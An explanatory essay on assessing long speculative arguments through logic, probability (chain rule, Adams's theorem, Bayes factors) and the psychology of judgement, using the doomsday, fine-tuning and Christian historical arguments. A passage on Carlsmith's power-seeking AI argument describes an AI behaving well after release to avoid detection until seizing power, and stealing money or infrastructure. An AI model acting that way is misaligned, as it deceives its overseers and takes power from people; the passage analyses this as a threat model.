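# How to judge long speculative arguments that no observation can check

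## What makes an argument impossible to check by observation?

Philosophers, cosmologists and people who study risk sometimes argue for far-reaching conclusions that nobody can test by experiment, such as that humanity will probably die out sooner than most people expect, that countless other universes exist, or that people will lose control of the world to artificial intelligence (AI). These arguments tend to be long, and most of their steps are uncertain. A reader cannot wait and see whether the conclusion is true, and so can only examine the argument itself. Logic, probability theory and the psychology of judgement all offer ways to do this. The same methods apply to everyday arguments, where they are easier to learn.

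### The parts of an argument

Ana reads the weather forecast at breakfast and reasons in three steps:

1. The forecast gives heavy rain for this afternoon, so it will rain this afternoon.
2. It will rain this afternoon, so it will be raining when I walk home.
3. It will be raining when I walk home, so without an umbrella I will get wet.

A premise is a claim that an argument uses without proving it. In Ana's argument, the forecast is a premise. The claim that it will rain this afternoon is the conclusion of one step and the starting point of the next. An argument chain is an argument in which each step relies on the steps before it. Real chains can be much longer than Ana's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, a complex argument may contain tens or hundreds of premises, in layers, with intermediate conclusions that serve as premises for further conclusions.

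Ana also relies on hidden premises, which are premises that an argument needs but does not state. Her second step works only if the rain lasts until she leaves work. Most hidden premises are harmless. *Implicit Premises*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, gives the example of Sally, who can't come hiking because she has a broken leg. Nobody needs to be told that people with broken legs can't hike. A hidden premise causes trouble when it is debatable. Someone who argues that bungee-jumping should be illegal because it is dangerous has left out the claim that governments should ban dangerous things, and many listeners would object to that claim.

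Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact all true. A valid argument can still have absurd premises. *Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that if all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, then all toasters are time-travel devices. The opposite failure, invalid reasoning from true premises, is harder to notice because the conclusion may be true as well. For example, all popes live at the Vatican, and John Paul II lived at the Vatican, so John Paul II was a pope. The conclusion doesn't follow, because other people live there too. The same pattern of reasoning leads to the false conclusion that the Earth is a basketball, since all basketballs are round and so is the Earth.

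An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. Ana may get soaked on a dry day because a pipe bursts, so finding a flaw in her reasoning does not show that she will stay dry.

None of Ana's steps is valid as it stands. She could make the first valid by adding that forecasts of rain always come true, but that is false. W. W. Norton's chapter gives a similar example about cold fronts. The premise "cold fronts always bring rain" would make an argument for rain tomorrow valid but is false, while "cold fronts usually bring rain" is true but makes the conclusion only probable. The same choice arises in most speculative arguments, which is why judging them involves probability.

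A chain needs conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability of B supposing that A is true. It equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability of A. For Ana's second step, it is the probability of rain during her walk supposing that it rains this afternoon, which is much higher than the probability of rain during her walk if she knows nothing about the day.

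It is easy to get a conditional probability backwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with the Americans who were alive on January 1, 2000. About 0.9% of them died during that year. Among those aged 75 or more, 8.2% died, so the probability of death given old age was 0.082. The probability of old age given death was 0.57, because more than half of the people who died were old. Bayes' rule connects the two numbers:

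P(B|A) = P(A|B) × P(B) / P(A)

The probability of a hypothesis B once A is known equals the probability of A if B is true, multiplied by the probability of B before A is known, and divided by the overall probability of A. If B is death during 2000 and A is an age of 75 or more, this gives 0.57 × 0.0087 / 0.0604, which is again 0.082.

An observation makes a conclusion more probable only if the observation is more likely when the conclusion is true than when it is false. If it is equally likely either way, the conclusion's probability doesn't change. So people can't check an argument by observation when everything they could observe in time is about as likely whether the conclusion is true or false.

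### Where the observation goes missing

Three arguments of this sort have drawn long disputes. The first is the doomsday argument, which starts from the order in which people are born. If humanity were to last for ages and number many trillions, anyone alive today would be among the very earliest humans, which seems improbable. The argument concludes that humanity will probably end sooner than other evidence would suggest. *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom, 2002) examines the family of problems to which this argument belongs.

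The constants of nature appear to be fine-tuned for life, meaning that slightly different values would have ruled it out. Some physicists and philosophers infer that a great many universes exist, with different constants, and that living things find themselves in a universe fit for life because they could not exist in any other kind.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the best-known careful version of the argument that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe. Its six premises lead from people building AI systems that can plan and pursue objectives to humans permanently losing power by 2070. The main idea is that power helps with almost any objective, so a very capable system with the wrong objective would have a reason to take power from people and keep it.

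The doomsday argument starts from an observed place in the order of births, and the fine-tuning argument starts from the observed value of a physical constant. Both lack a further observation that would show whether the inference was right, but for different reasons.

Other universes, by hypothesis, have no causal contact with this one, so nobody will ever observe them. A theory that implies many universes may still make testable predictions about this universe. The theory of cosmic inflation, which says that the early universe expanded extremely fast, agrees well with measurements of the oldest light in the sky. But only some versions of inflation keep producing new universes forever, so this agreement settles little about what exists elsewhere. Friederich, a philosopher who has worked on the inference from fine-tuning, is sceptical about the prospects of finding independent evidence for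 any specific theory of many universes.

Human extinction could be observed, but too late for anyone to learn from it. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) contrasts extinction with disasters such as plague and AIDS, which have struck many times and so shaped people's attitudes to risk through trial and error. Each year of survival is also an observation, but it provides only weak evidence. Someone who expects humanity to last a few centuries and someone who expects it to last a million years both predict survival this year with near certainty, so by Bayes' rule surviving the year barely changes the odds between their views.

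People can observe some steps of the argument about AI but not others. Carlsmith chose 2070 as the date to remind readers that many of them should expect to live to see whether the claims hold. Well before any catastrophe, people could check several of these claims, including whether companies can build the AI systems in question, whether they have strong reasons to, and whether systems in use start to seek power in ways that do serious harm. Carlsmith finds it plausible that failures would become more severe over time, with AI systems stealing money or seizing control of infrastructure, and that people would contain them and respond with product recalls, laws and international agreements.

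Observation can't usefully check the step from serious damage to permanent loss of power, because by the time anyone could confirm it, the people who needed to know would have no power left to act. A quiet period before then offers only limited comfort. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term objectives might behave well for a long time after its release because open power-seeking was not yet worth the risk of detection. Good behaviour would be nearly as probable from that system as from a harmless one, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

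### Why feedback matters

Ana predicts each day whether she will need an umbrella, and by evening she knows whether she was right. After a few years she should be a decent judge, even without spelling out her reasoning. People who have spent years on speculative arguments may not develop a similar feel for the good ones, because they can't check by observation which ones were right.

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists report that they expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but mostly did not. They concluded that trustworthy intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues, and a real chance to learn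 those cues through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some recognised life-threatening infections in infants before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Experts who make long-term political forecasts do not meet the conditions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed such experts for years and found them no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that this was mainly because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead. Larrick and Feiler's later handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*, describes a clear consensus that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

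Speculative argument chains fail the second condition almost by definition. A philosopher can assess arguments about other universes for forty years without learning which were right. Nobody has a record of past doomsday arguments sorted by whether they came true. Whether these subjects meet the first condition is less clear. A forecast about AI and society several decades out looks a lot like the political forecasts that Tetlock's experts did badly on. The inference to many universes isn't a forecast, and there may be stable rules for drawing such inferences well, but practice without learning the outcomes is a poor way to find them.

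People who make such arguments can still learn how their colleagues react. That has some value, and researchers in many practical fields identify experts by asking their peers. But Kahneman and Klein require evidence that the consensus reflects successful performance. A fire captain's colleagues can point to how far the fires spread, while colleagues judging an argument about other universes can point only to how convincing they found it.

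Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked them by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made the hunches come true. Praise from readers who already share an author's assumptions may mislead the author in a similar but milder way.

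Confidence cannot substitute for observation because, according to Kahneman and Klein, it often depends on how coherent people's information is rather than how good it is. Authors revise a long argument until it is coherent, so we should expect it to feel more convincing than it should. Expertise in a related area also helps less than one might hope, since professionals are seldom expert in everything they do. For example, cosmologists soon learn of errors in their calculations about the early universe, but they get no such correction on whether other universes exist.

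### The contrast with mathematics

People rightly trust many long mathematical arguments, though mathematicians also work without observation. In a review that Kahneman and Klein cite, the psychologist James Shanteau listed mathematicians, test pilots and chess masters among the professions with genuine expertise, and stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those without it.

A mathematician can verify each step of a proof on its own. The proof starts from axioms that everyone involved has accepted and proceeds by rules that everyone can apply. Logicians have also built artificial languages in which, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the grammar of a sentence matches its logical form, so that fixed rules can determine whether an argument is valid. A computer can then do the checking. Errors come to light when somebody checks the line that contains them, which gives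 mathematicians the quick, clear feedback that speculative philosophers lack. A chain of valid steps is itself valid, however long it is.

Translating a speculative argument into symbols would settle whether its steps are valid. But rules of inference can't establish whether a capable AI system would in fact seek power, which depends on the world, or whether "power" means the same thing in the second line and the ninth, which depends on how the argument uses the word.

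### The errors to look for

Since no outcome will reveal a mistake in time, someone has to find it by examining the argument. There are six main kinds of mistake, and even Ana's short chain could contain all of them.

- A false premise. Ana was looking at yesterday's forecast.
- A hidden premise that nobody examined. She took it for granted that the rain would last until she left work, and it stops at three.
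- An invalid step. At lunch she sees a wet pavement and concludes that the rain has begun, because rain makes pavements wet. So do street-cleaning machines. The argument about the pope has the same flaw.
- A word that changes meaning. The forecaster's "afternoon" ends at six, and Ana, who leaves at half past six, still calls that the afternoon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* has a starker case: death is the end of life, happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness. A thesis that comes in a weak and a strong version can cause similar trouble, if people defend the weak one and then rely on the strong one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related complaint about the AI argument, that the leading defences of its claim about power do not establish that claim in the strong form the argument needs.
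- Badly combined uncertainty. Ana is fairly sure of each step, and so she feels just as sure of the last line as of the first.
- A possibility left out. A colleague offers her a lift. The same encyclopedia article has a chain that runs from not going to college to having no degree, from there to having no good job, and from there to an unhappy life. The weakness is in the last two links, because some people find good work without a degree and some enjoy life without good work.

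## How does doubt add up from one step to the next?

Ana can use probability theory to work out how much less sure she should be of the last line of her umbrella argument than of the first. The answer depends heavily on how the truth of each step affects the probability of the others, which people often forget to consider.

### Multiplying along the chain

The rule for combining steps follows from the definition of conditional probability, P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives

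P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

To add a third claim, C, treat "A and B" as a single claim and apply the same rule again:

P(A and B and C) = P(A and B) × P(C|A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

This is the chain rule, and it extends to any number of claims. Each new claim multiplies the result by the probability that it is true if all the earlier claims are.

Suppose Ana spells out her argument in six claims and gives each a probability of 0.9, supposing that the ones before it are true.

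| Claim | Probability that this claim and all earlier ones are true |
|---|---|
| The forecast she read was today's | 0.90 |
| It will rain this afternoon | 0.81 |
| The rain will last until she leaves work | 0.73 |
| Nobody will offer her a lift | 0.66 |
| She will find no shelter on the way | 0.59 |
| The rain will be heavy enough to soak through her coat | 0.53 |

Ana can be confident of any one of these steps, but the chance that all six hold is only slightly more than half. That result depends heavily on the probability she gives each step. At 0.99 per step it would be 0.94, and at 0.8 it would be 0.26.

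Each factor must be the probability of its claim assuming the earlier claims are true. Where Ana lives, it may be raining at six in the evening on only one day in five. But if it has rained all afternoon, the probability of rain at six may be about 0.9. If she used 0.2 for the third claim, her product would be far too low.

### Premises judged one at a time

If a reader assigns each of six premises a probability of 0.9, considered on its own, those numbers don't determine the probability that all six are true.

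If an argument has six premises, each with a probability of 0.9, the probability that all six are true is between 0.4 and 0.9, depending on how often they are false together. Each premise is false in one of ten equally likely cases. If all six are false in the same case, they are all true in the other nine, so their conjunction (the claim that all of them are true) has a probability of 0.9. If each is false in a different case, they are all true in only four, so the conjunction has a probability of 0.4. In general, a conjunction is never more probable than its least probable member, and its probability of being false is at most the sum of its members' probabilities of being false.

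The chain rule holds in both cases, but the conditional probabilities differ. When the six premises fail together, the first factor is 0.9 and the other five are 1, because if one premise is true they all are. The product is therefore 0.9. When the premises fail on separate days, the factors are 9/10, 8/9, 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5, which multiply to 0.4.

The probability is again 0.53 if the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of some does not change the probability of the others. Anyone who judges premises separately and then multiplies their probabilities tacitly assumes that they are independent, and often they are not. Premises that rest on the same source tend to fail together. Other premises make each other less likely. If an investor's plan needs both high oil prices and prosperous airlines, the conditions that favour one tend to hurt the other.

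The philosopher Ernest Adams defined the uncertainty of a claim as one minus its probability, and proved that the uncertainty of any valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only when at least one premise is false. The probability of that is no greater than the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false, since the sum counts cases where several premises are false more than once. If an argument has six premises, each with a probability of 0.9, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 0.6, so its probability is at least 0.4.

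The theorem can be applied without knowing how the premises are related. A short argument from secure premises can still support its conclusion well, since five premises with a probability of 0.99 each give the conclusion a probability of at least 0.95. With a hundred such premises, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

Adams's theorem applies to valid arguments, but most steps in a speculative chain are merely probable. *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions* (Kyburg 2013) explains that we can, in principle, make the inference valid by moving all the uncertainty into the premises. For example, Ana can add the premise that if it rains this afternoon, it will still be raining when she walks home, and attach her doubt to that. Kyburg thinks that people don't usually reason this way and that it can be simpler to leave the doubt in the inference. Either method works for adding up doubt,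 as long as the doubt is counted.

### Other ways for the conclusion to be true

The chain rule gives the probability that every step holds. Ana wants to know whether she will get wet, which is a different question, since a pipe might burst on a dry day. The law of total probability covers both possibilities. For a conclusion C and any claim A,

P(C) = P(C|A) × P(A) + P(C|not A) × P(not A)

All six of Ana's steps hold with probability 0.53, and in that case she certainly gets wet. With probability 0.47, at least one step fails. If she gets wet anyway in a fifth of those cases, that adds 0.09, and her total probability of getting wet is 0.62. The added amount can't be negative, so the product of the steps' probabilities is a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion.

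A conclusion may be much more probable than the premise that supports it. In one of Kyburg's examples, the probability of rain tomorrow is between 0.2 and 0.3, and rain will make the ground wet. It follows only that the probability of wet ground is between 0.2 and 1, because the ground may get wet in some other way.

A low product of the steps' probabilities therefore does not by itself show that a conclusion is improbable. A critic also needs to show that other routes to the conclusion are unlikely, or that there are none because the conclusion includes every step. The critic also needs to avoid the multiple-stage fallacy, which is making a claim look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying probabilities that are too low.

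### The dispute over dwindling probabilities

Philosophers of religion argued over these points for almost two decades. The main parties were Christians who disagreed about whether historical evidence can support Christian belief. Richard Swinburne had built a historical case in *Revelation* (1992). Alvin Plantinga thought that no such case could be strong enough, and that people come to believe through the work of the Holy Spirit. In *Why Necessary?*, a section of *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), he tried to show how much probability a historical case loses from step to step.

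Plantinga introduces the method with the example of a party. Paul is there with probability 0.9, and Eleonore is there with probability 0.9 if Paul is, so the probability that Eleonore is there is at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Vonnie is there with probability 0.8 if Eleonore is, and Jim is there with probability 0.95 if Vonnie is. Multiplying 0.81 by these two numbers gives a minimum probability of about 0.616 that Jim is there.

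The historical argument has six steps and concludes that the central Christian claims are true: people need salvation, Jesus was God incarnate, his death atoned for sin, and salvation is open to everyone. Plantinga gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps and a body of shared background knowledge.

| Step | Plantinga's probability |
|---|---|
| God exists | at least 0.9 |
| God would make some kind of revelation to humankind | 0.9 to 1 |
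| Jesus's teachings could sensibly be extended to the central claims | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| In raising Jesus, God endorsed his teachings | 0.9 |
| The extension of those teachings to the central claims is true | 0.7 to 0.9 |

Plantinga meant these values to be generous, since Swinburne had argued only that God's existence is more probable than not. Multiplying the lower ends of the ranges gives 0.21, and multiplying the midpoints gives about 0.35. Plantinga admits it is "ludicrous" to put exact numbers on such claims, but holds that even vague reasoning should roughly follow the rules of probability.

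Plantinga wants to expose the mistake of adding each intermediate conclusion to the background knowledge as if it were now certain. For example, a rolled die probably won't land on one, probably won't land on two, and so on for every face. Someone who accepts all six claims has concluded that the die will land on no face at all. Each claim has an uncertainty of one sixth, yet their conjunction is certainly false, which is the worst case that Adams's theorem allows.

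Treating one probable claim as certain can be harmless. Kyburg gives the example of people who predict rain from a barometer and take its reading to be the true air pressure. The error this causes in their probability of rain can't be larger than the probability that the reading is wrong. The error can be much larger when an argument treats six claims as certain and each has a probability of only 0.9.

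Plantinga claimed that this kind of argument establishes only that Christian doctrine is not terribly unlikely, which would leave someone with no other grounds an agnostic. He did not say that the doctrine is improbable, and a lower bound of 0.35 does not show that it is. In *Rationality and public evidence*, Plantinga (2001) adds that even 0.9 would not be enough for belief. Someone who hears that the chance of rain is 0.9 should believe that rain is very likely, not that it will rain. People can accept the arithmetic and still reject this view of what belief requires.

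Swinburne (2004), in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, began by pointing out that the central claims could be true even if some of the six steps are false. For example, God might have raised Jesus to endorse the teaching of the church that Jesus founded, rather than Jesus's own teaching. Plantinga had acknowledged such possibilities with the words "at least", but had not accounted for them. Swinburne is right that their probabilities must be added in. How much they add is unclear, since he gives no figures and allows that this example may not be very probable.

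Swinburne also objected that the same argument would undermine any long piece of reasoning in history or science, where people plainly reach very probable conclusions. Suppose we draw 90 of 100 widgets at random and all 90 are red. The probability that all 100 are red is then perhaps 0.9. But this is the product of ten conditional probabilities, one for each remaining widget, so they must average more than 0.98.

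Suppose 90 of 100 widgets have been sampled and all are red. If every number of red widgets from 0 to 100 was equally likely before sampling, the 91st widget is red with probability 91/92, the next with probability 92/93, and so on up to 100/101. Multiplying these gives a probability of 91/101, or about 0.90, that the remaining ten are all red. Suppose instead that a machine painted each widget independently, with a 90% chance of red. The sample is then no guide to the other ten, and the probability that they are all red is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. Both calculations have ten steps, but the first gives a higher probability because the earlier widgets are evidence about the later ones.

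So Swinburne's example shows that long chains don't have to end in low probabilities, but not that the steps of the historical argument support one another as closely as the widgets do. Swinburne seems to agree, and says that everything depends on the details when he discusses a page of claims about Julius Caesar.

Swinburne's other complaint was about when the evidence comes in. At breakfast, Ana might give rain this afternoon a probability of 0.7. At five o'clock, when she can see rain from her office, she might give 0.95 to the longer claim that it has rained this afternoon and will still be raining when she leaves. The longer claim is now more probable than the shorter one was at breakfast because she has more evidence. On the same evidence, it could never be more probable than the shorter one. Swinburne says that *Revelation* had brought in new historical evidence at each stage, though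 it didn't express this in terms of probability.

Timothy McGrew (2004) had made a similar criticism in *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* As the philosopher William Lane Craig summarises it, Plantinga held the evidence fixed while making the hypothesis more and more specific. An estimate of the probability of God's existence usually rests on general facts, such as an orderly universe, and leaves out reports of an empty tomb. If those reports are good evidence, they also make God's existence more probable. So once they are included, the probability of the resurrection can be higher than the estimate for God's existence made without them.

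This criticism is correct, but accepting it raises the final probability only slightly. Plantinga had already set the probability of God's existence at 0.9 or more for the sake of argument, and raising it to 1 would lift the product from 0.35 to less than 0.4. Most of the drop in probability comes from later steps, such as the resurrection, where Plantinga was already trying to take the historical evidence into account. Critics who want a high final probability have to argue that his values for those steps are too low.

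Craig uses the example of Cygnus X-1, which most astronomers think is a black hole. That conclusion relies on about six hypotheses, including general relativity and estimates of the object's mass and size. Craig argues that if each hypothesis had a probability of 0.9, the probability of the conclusion would dwindle until no astronomer could reasonably draw it, so something must be wrong with Plantinga's reasoning. But six steps at 0.9 would leave 0.53. If astronomers are entitled to more confidence than that, the natural explanation is that their steps have probabilities well above 0.9 or that they have other evidence, and neither is a reason to stop multiplying the probabilities.

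According to Craig, Plantinga (2006), in *Historical Arguments and Dwindling Probabilities*, accepted McGrew's analysis and said that the objection applied only to Swinburne's first formulation of the argument. Swinburne replied that he had always intended an argument along McGrew's lines. Timothy and Lydia McGrew (2006) published a rejoinder, *On the historical argument*, in the same issue of the journal. Portugal, in *Plantinga e a Justificação Bayesiana de crenças*, later argued that the problem vanishes altogether in a Bayesian approach. That seems too strong, since Bayesians also use the chain rule, and adding a claim to a conjunction still can't make it more probable on fixed evidence.

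In 2009 another philosopher, Thomas Crisp, revived the objection in a more careful form. If the resurrection was an act of God, it cannot be more probable than God's existence on the same evidence. So if the probability of God's existence starts at around 0.5 and the resurrection ends up very probable, the historical evidence must have raised the probability of God's existence a great deal. The size of that increase depends on the Bayes factor, the probability of the evidence if God exists divided by its probability if God does not. Crisp thought that nobody could say how likely this evidence would be if some god existed, so the ratio was either unknowable or not far above 1. Even a ratio of 2 would raise a probability of 0.5 only to 0.67.

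Lydia McGrew (2018) replies to Crisp in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* by imagining that she has never heard of Croatia and receives an e-mail from a man named Ante Tiric, who says that he lives there and asks about philosophy. She has no idea how likely a Croatian would be to write to her. The message should still convince her that there are Croatians and that Ante is one, because it would be very strange to receive it if Croatia did not exist. Crisp's reasoning implies that it should do little to convince her of either. A ratio of two probabilities can be large even when the top one is small or unknown, provided that the bottom one is far smaller.

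That reply succeeds against Crisp's general argument, but it leaves open whether the historical evidence is very improbable if there is no God. McGrew thinks it is and cites a large literature, but someone who finds it easy to explain the reports by error or legend will disagree. In the e-mail example, the corresponding probability is obviously tiny, because hardly anyone has a reason to invent a country.

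The participants disagree about how likely the later steps are and how improbable the testimony would be if it were false, and only historical work could settle that. They don't dispute any theorem, although several of them misapplied one at some point. To reach a probability of 0.9 by Plantinga's route alone, the six steps would have to average about 0.98.

### Chains and cables

In 1868 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce advised philosophers to trust a large and varied body of arguments over any single conclusive one. He said reasoning should be like a cable, whose fibres may be very thin if there are enough of them and they are closely connected, rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. A chain of uncertain steps is weaker than its weakest step. If six steps each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all six hold is only 0.53.

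When separate pieces of evidence support the same claim, their combined strength is easiest to calculate with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its Bayes factor, which is 2 if the evidence is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. One such piece raises the probability of a claim from 0.5 to 0.67. Six such pieces, if they are independent, multiply the odds by 64 and raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.98. Discarding one of the six still leaves a probability of 0.97, whereas in an argument where each step depends on the one before, a single failed step removes all the support that the argument gave.

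That calculation assumes the pieces are independent both if the claim is true and if it is false. If all six are copies of one report, they support the claim no more than that one report does, and the probability stays at 0.67.

*A Cumulative Case Resurrection of Jesus*, a 2009 article by the McGrews, illustrates this with two witnesses, each with a Bayes factor of 10. Their combined factor is 100 if they are independent, but less if they may have colluded. Suppose each witness would certainly confirm a true story and would confirm a false one with probability 0.1. If there is an even chance that the second witness simply repeats the first, a false story gets both confirmations with probability 0.055, and the combined factor drops from 100 to about 18.

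The McGrews apply the method to thirteen witnesses of the risen Jesus, giving each a factor of 1,000 and multiplying to get 10^39. They concede that the witnesses were probably not independent, but argue that this makes their case stronger, because people who knew they were lying would be unlikely to encourage one another to face death. They also assume that the gospels and Acts are generally reliable about ordinary facts.

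Even if the McGrews' argument about liars is right, their combined factor of 10^39 is hard to defend. Suppose there is one chance in a million that, had the resurrection not happened, some shared cause would still have produced all thirteen testimonies. Then the combined factor cannot be larger than a million, however many witnesses there are. To defend 10^39, the McGrews would have to rule out every such cause with more confidence than anyone has about the first century or about their own reasoning.

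## What do people get wrong when they judge a chain by intuition?

Most readers judge a long argument by their overall impression rather than by giving each step a probability and calculating the result. Psychologists have tested this kind of judgement on short problems whose right answers they can calculate. They have found that some mistakes recur, making a conclusion seem either too probable or too improbable.

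### Treating a likely step as settled

In *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs*, Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2015) asked people to reason about snails in a lake. Juga snails make a lake lose both its sculpin fish and its crayfish. Scuta snails make it lose sculpin, and aspera snails make it lose crayfish. Crescent Lake has lost both animals, so it has either juga snails or the other two kinds together. Most people prefer the explanation with one cause, juga snails.

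Participants then judged the probability that the lake also had bacterial growth, which depends on the snails. By the law of total probability, they should count both explanations, weighting each by its probability.

Each participant read three stories of this kind. In one, bacteria "occasionally" grow whichever explanation is right. In another, they "usually" grow if the likelier explanation is right, and in a third, they "usually" grow if its rival is right. Changing "occasionally" to "usually" for either explanation should raise the answer.

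About 120 people took part in each experiment. In the first, they only chose an explanation. In the second, they gave each explanation a probability, and those who favoured juga snails gave them 66% on average and the rival 34%. In experiment 3A the psychologists gave participants similar probabilities, and in 3B they added that "occasionally" meant about 20% of the time and "usually" about 80%. These are the average answers, in percent, of the participants who consistently favoured the first explanation.

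| Experiment | "Occasionally" for both | "Usually" for the likelier explanation | "Usually" for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 72 | 49 |
| 2 | 60 | 71 | 59 |
| 3A | 66 | 71 | 61 |
| 3B | 34 | 65 | 48 |
| Correct answer in 3B | 20 | 59 | 41 |

In the first three experiments, people answered as if the rival, less likely explanation were impossible. The evidence is strongest in experiment 1, where attaching "usually" to the likelier explanation raised the answer by 21 points. Attaching it to the rival, which was half as likely, should have raised the answer by about 10 points, but the answer fell by 2. Experiment 2 is less decisive because the likelier explanation moved the answer by only 10 points, so the rival should have moved it by only about 5.

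Participants in experiment 3B did better, raising their answers by 14 points for the rival when they should have raised them by 21. So people can see that the less likely explanation matters, but they seem not to use it unless they have all the numbers in front of them. Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020) report the same pattern across eight studies in *Belief digitization*. They think it occurs because people have trouble simulating what would happen in several hypothetical worlds.

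If Ana reasons like this about her six claims, she will treat each one as settled before she considers the next, and end up 90% sure instead of 53%.

Psychologists had suspected something like this for decades. In December 1973, the journal *Organizational Behavior and Human Performance* published a group of articles on cascaded inference, which is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis through uncertain intermediate events. Schum (1973) noted in the introduction that these chains are often long. In the same issue, Gettys, Kelly and Peterson proposed the best guess hypothesis, that people treat the most likely answer at one stage as true at the next.

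The US Army wanted to know how well its intelligence analysts would cope with such chains. Johnson and Halpin (1974), in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, gave 18 enlisted men 24 problems about identifying an unknown enemy division. The men had information about the division itself, or only about one of its battalions or a company within a battalion. Information about a company is weaker evidence, because the same type of company can belong to several types of battalion, and the same type of battalion to several types of division. The men did not allow enough for this, so their answers overshot the correct probabilities by more when there were more stages between the evidence and the division.

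### Can people be prompted to remember the rival?

Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross found in 1994 that people also ignore unlikely categories. In *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, Murphy, Chen and Ross describe a version of the task with coloured shapes drawn by imaginary children. Federico has drawn seven squares and Cyrus four. When a new square turns up, people think there is about a two in three chance that Federico drew it. They then have to guess its colour, and their guess will depend on whether they consider only Federico's squares or count Cyrus's as well.

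Murphy and colleagues randomly assigned 48 people to one of two forms of the question. When they asked who had most likely drawn the shape and how probable that was, 34% of the guesses about colour took both children into account. When they asked for a probability for every child, 69% did. They concluded that asking about every child helps by keeping the other child in mind rather than by teaching people the principle. Across their experiments, about a quarter of participants used both categories consistently.

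This remedy did not help the participants in the second snail experiment, who also wrote down a probability for each explanation. Perhaps the drawings made the difference, since people could count squares but could not calculate with a word like "occasionally". That would fit the better results in experiment 3B.

Dewitt, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Categorical Belief Updating Under Uncertainty*, found that people avoided the calculation in two ways. They told 225 people about two early-warning tests for cancer. On the relevant kinds of report, one test had been right six times out of seven and the other four times out of seven. The tests then disagreed about a new patient, and it might take twenty years to find out which was right. On the researchers' model, the better test has about a 0.61 probability of being right this time. That is below its past record, so people should slightly lower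 their estimate of its accuracy and also lower their estimate for the other test.

Only six people lowered their estimates for both tests. A third of the participants raised their estimate for the better test and lowered the other, and 81% of them said they had assumed the better test was right. Another third changed neither estimate, and most of them thought it would be wrong to change them before knowing for certain whether the patient had cancer. Both groups were about 75% sure that the better test was right, but the first group acted as if they were certain and the second as if they had learned nothing.

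Changing nothing was less of a mistake than it sounds. Participants had put the better test's general accuracy at just under 80%, so by their own figures it hardly needed adjusting. The weaker test did need adjusting, because they thought it was about 55% accurate in general but only 25% likely to be right this time.

Settling on the best guess can even be a good policy. In *Benefits of Commitment in Hierarchical Inference*, Qiu, Luu and Stocker simulated observers who estimated something, such as the direction of a movement, after deciding which category it belonged to. Observers with perfect memory were more accurate overall if they weighed every category. But if their memory of the evidence faded while they worked, they could do better by committing to the most likely category, because the commitment preserved some of what they had seen. These tasks had only one intermediate decision.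 A chain of twenty steps has twenty chances to commit to the wrong thing, and a reader who can look back at the text has much less need to protect the evidence from a fading memory.

### Judging several claims at once

People also misjudge combinations when they consider all the parts together. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between pairs of gambles, one depending on a single event and the other on a series of events. For example, drawing a red marble from a bag that is half red has a probability of 0.5. Drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, replacing the marble each time, has a probability of 0.48. The single draw is the better bet, but people tend to prefer the seven draws, apparently because each one is so likely to be red.

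People make the opposite error when any one of several events is enough to win. If 10% of the marbles in a bag are red, the chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven tries is 0.52, but people tend to think it is worse than even. Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates for a compound event stay too close to the probabilities of its components. They therefore overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will.

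The most famous experiment on conjunctions concerns a fictitious woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she was deeply concerned with discrimination. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked people to rank eight statements about her by probability. Most ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement can't be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman think people make it because they judge by resemblance. Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller, and people easily mistake the better match for the more probable claim.

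A detailed story about the future can benefit in the same way. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture and can make it seem more likely, but it also adds another claim that has to be true.

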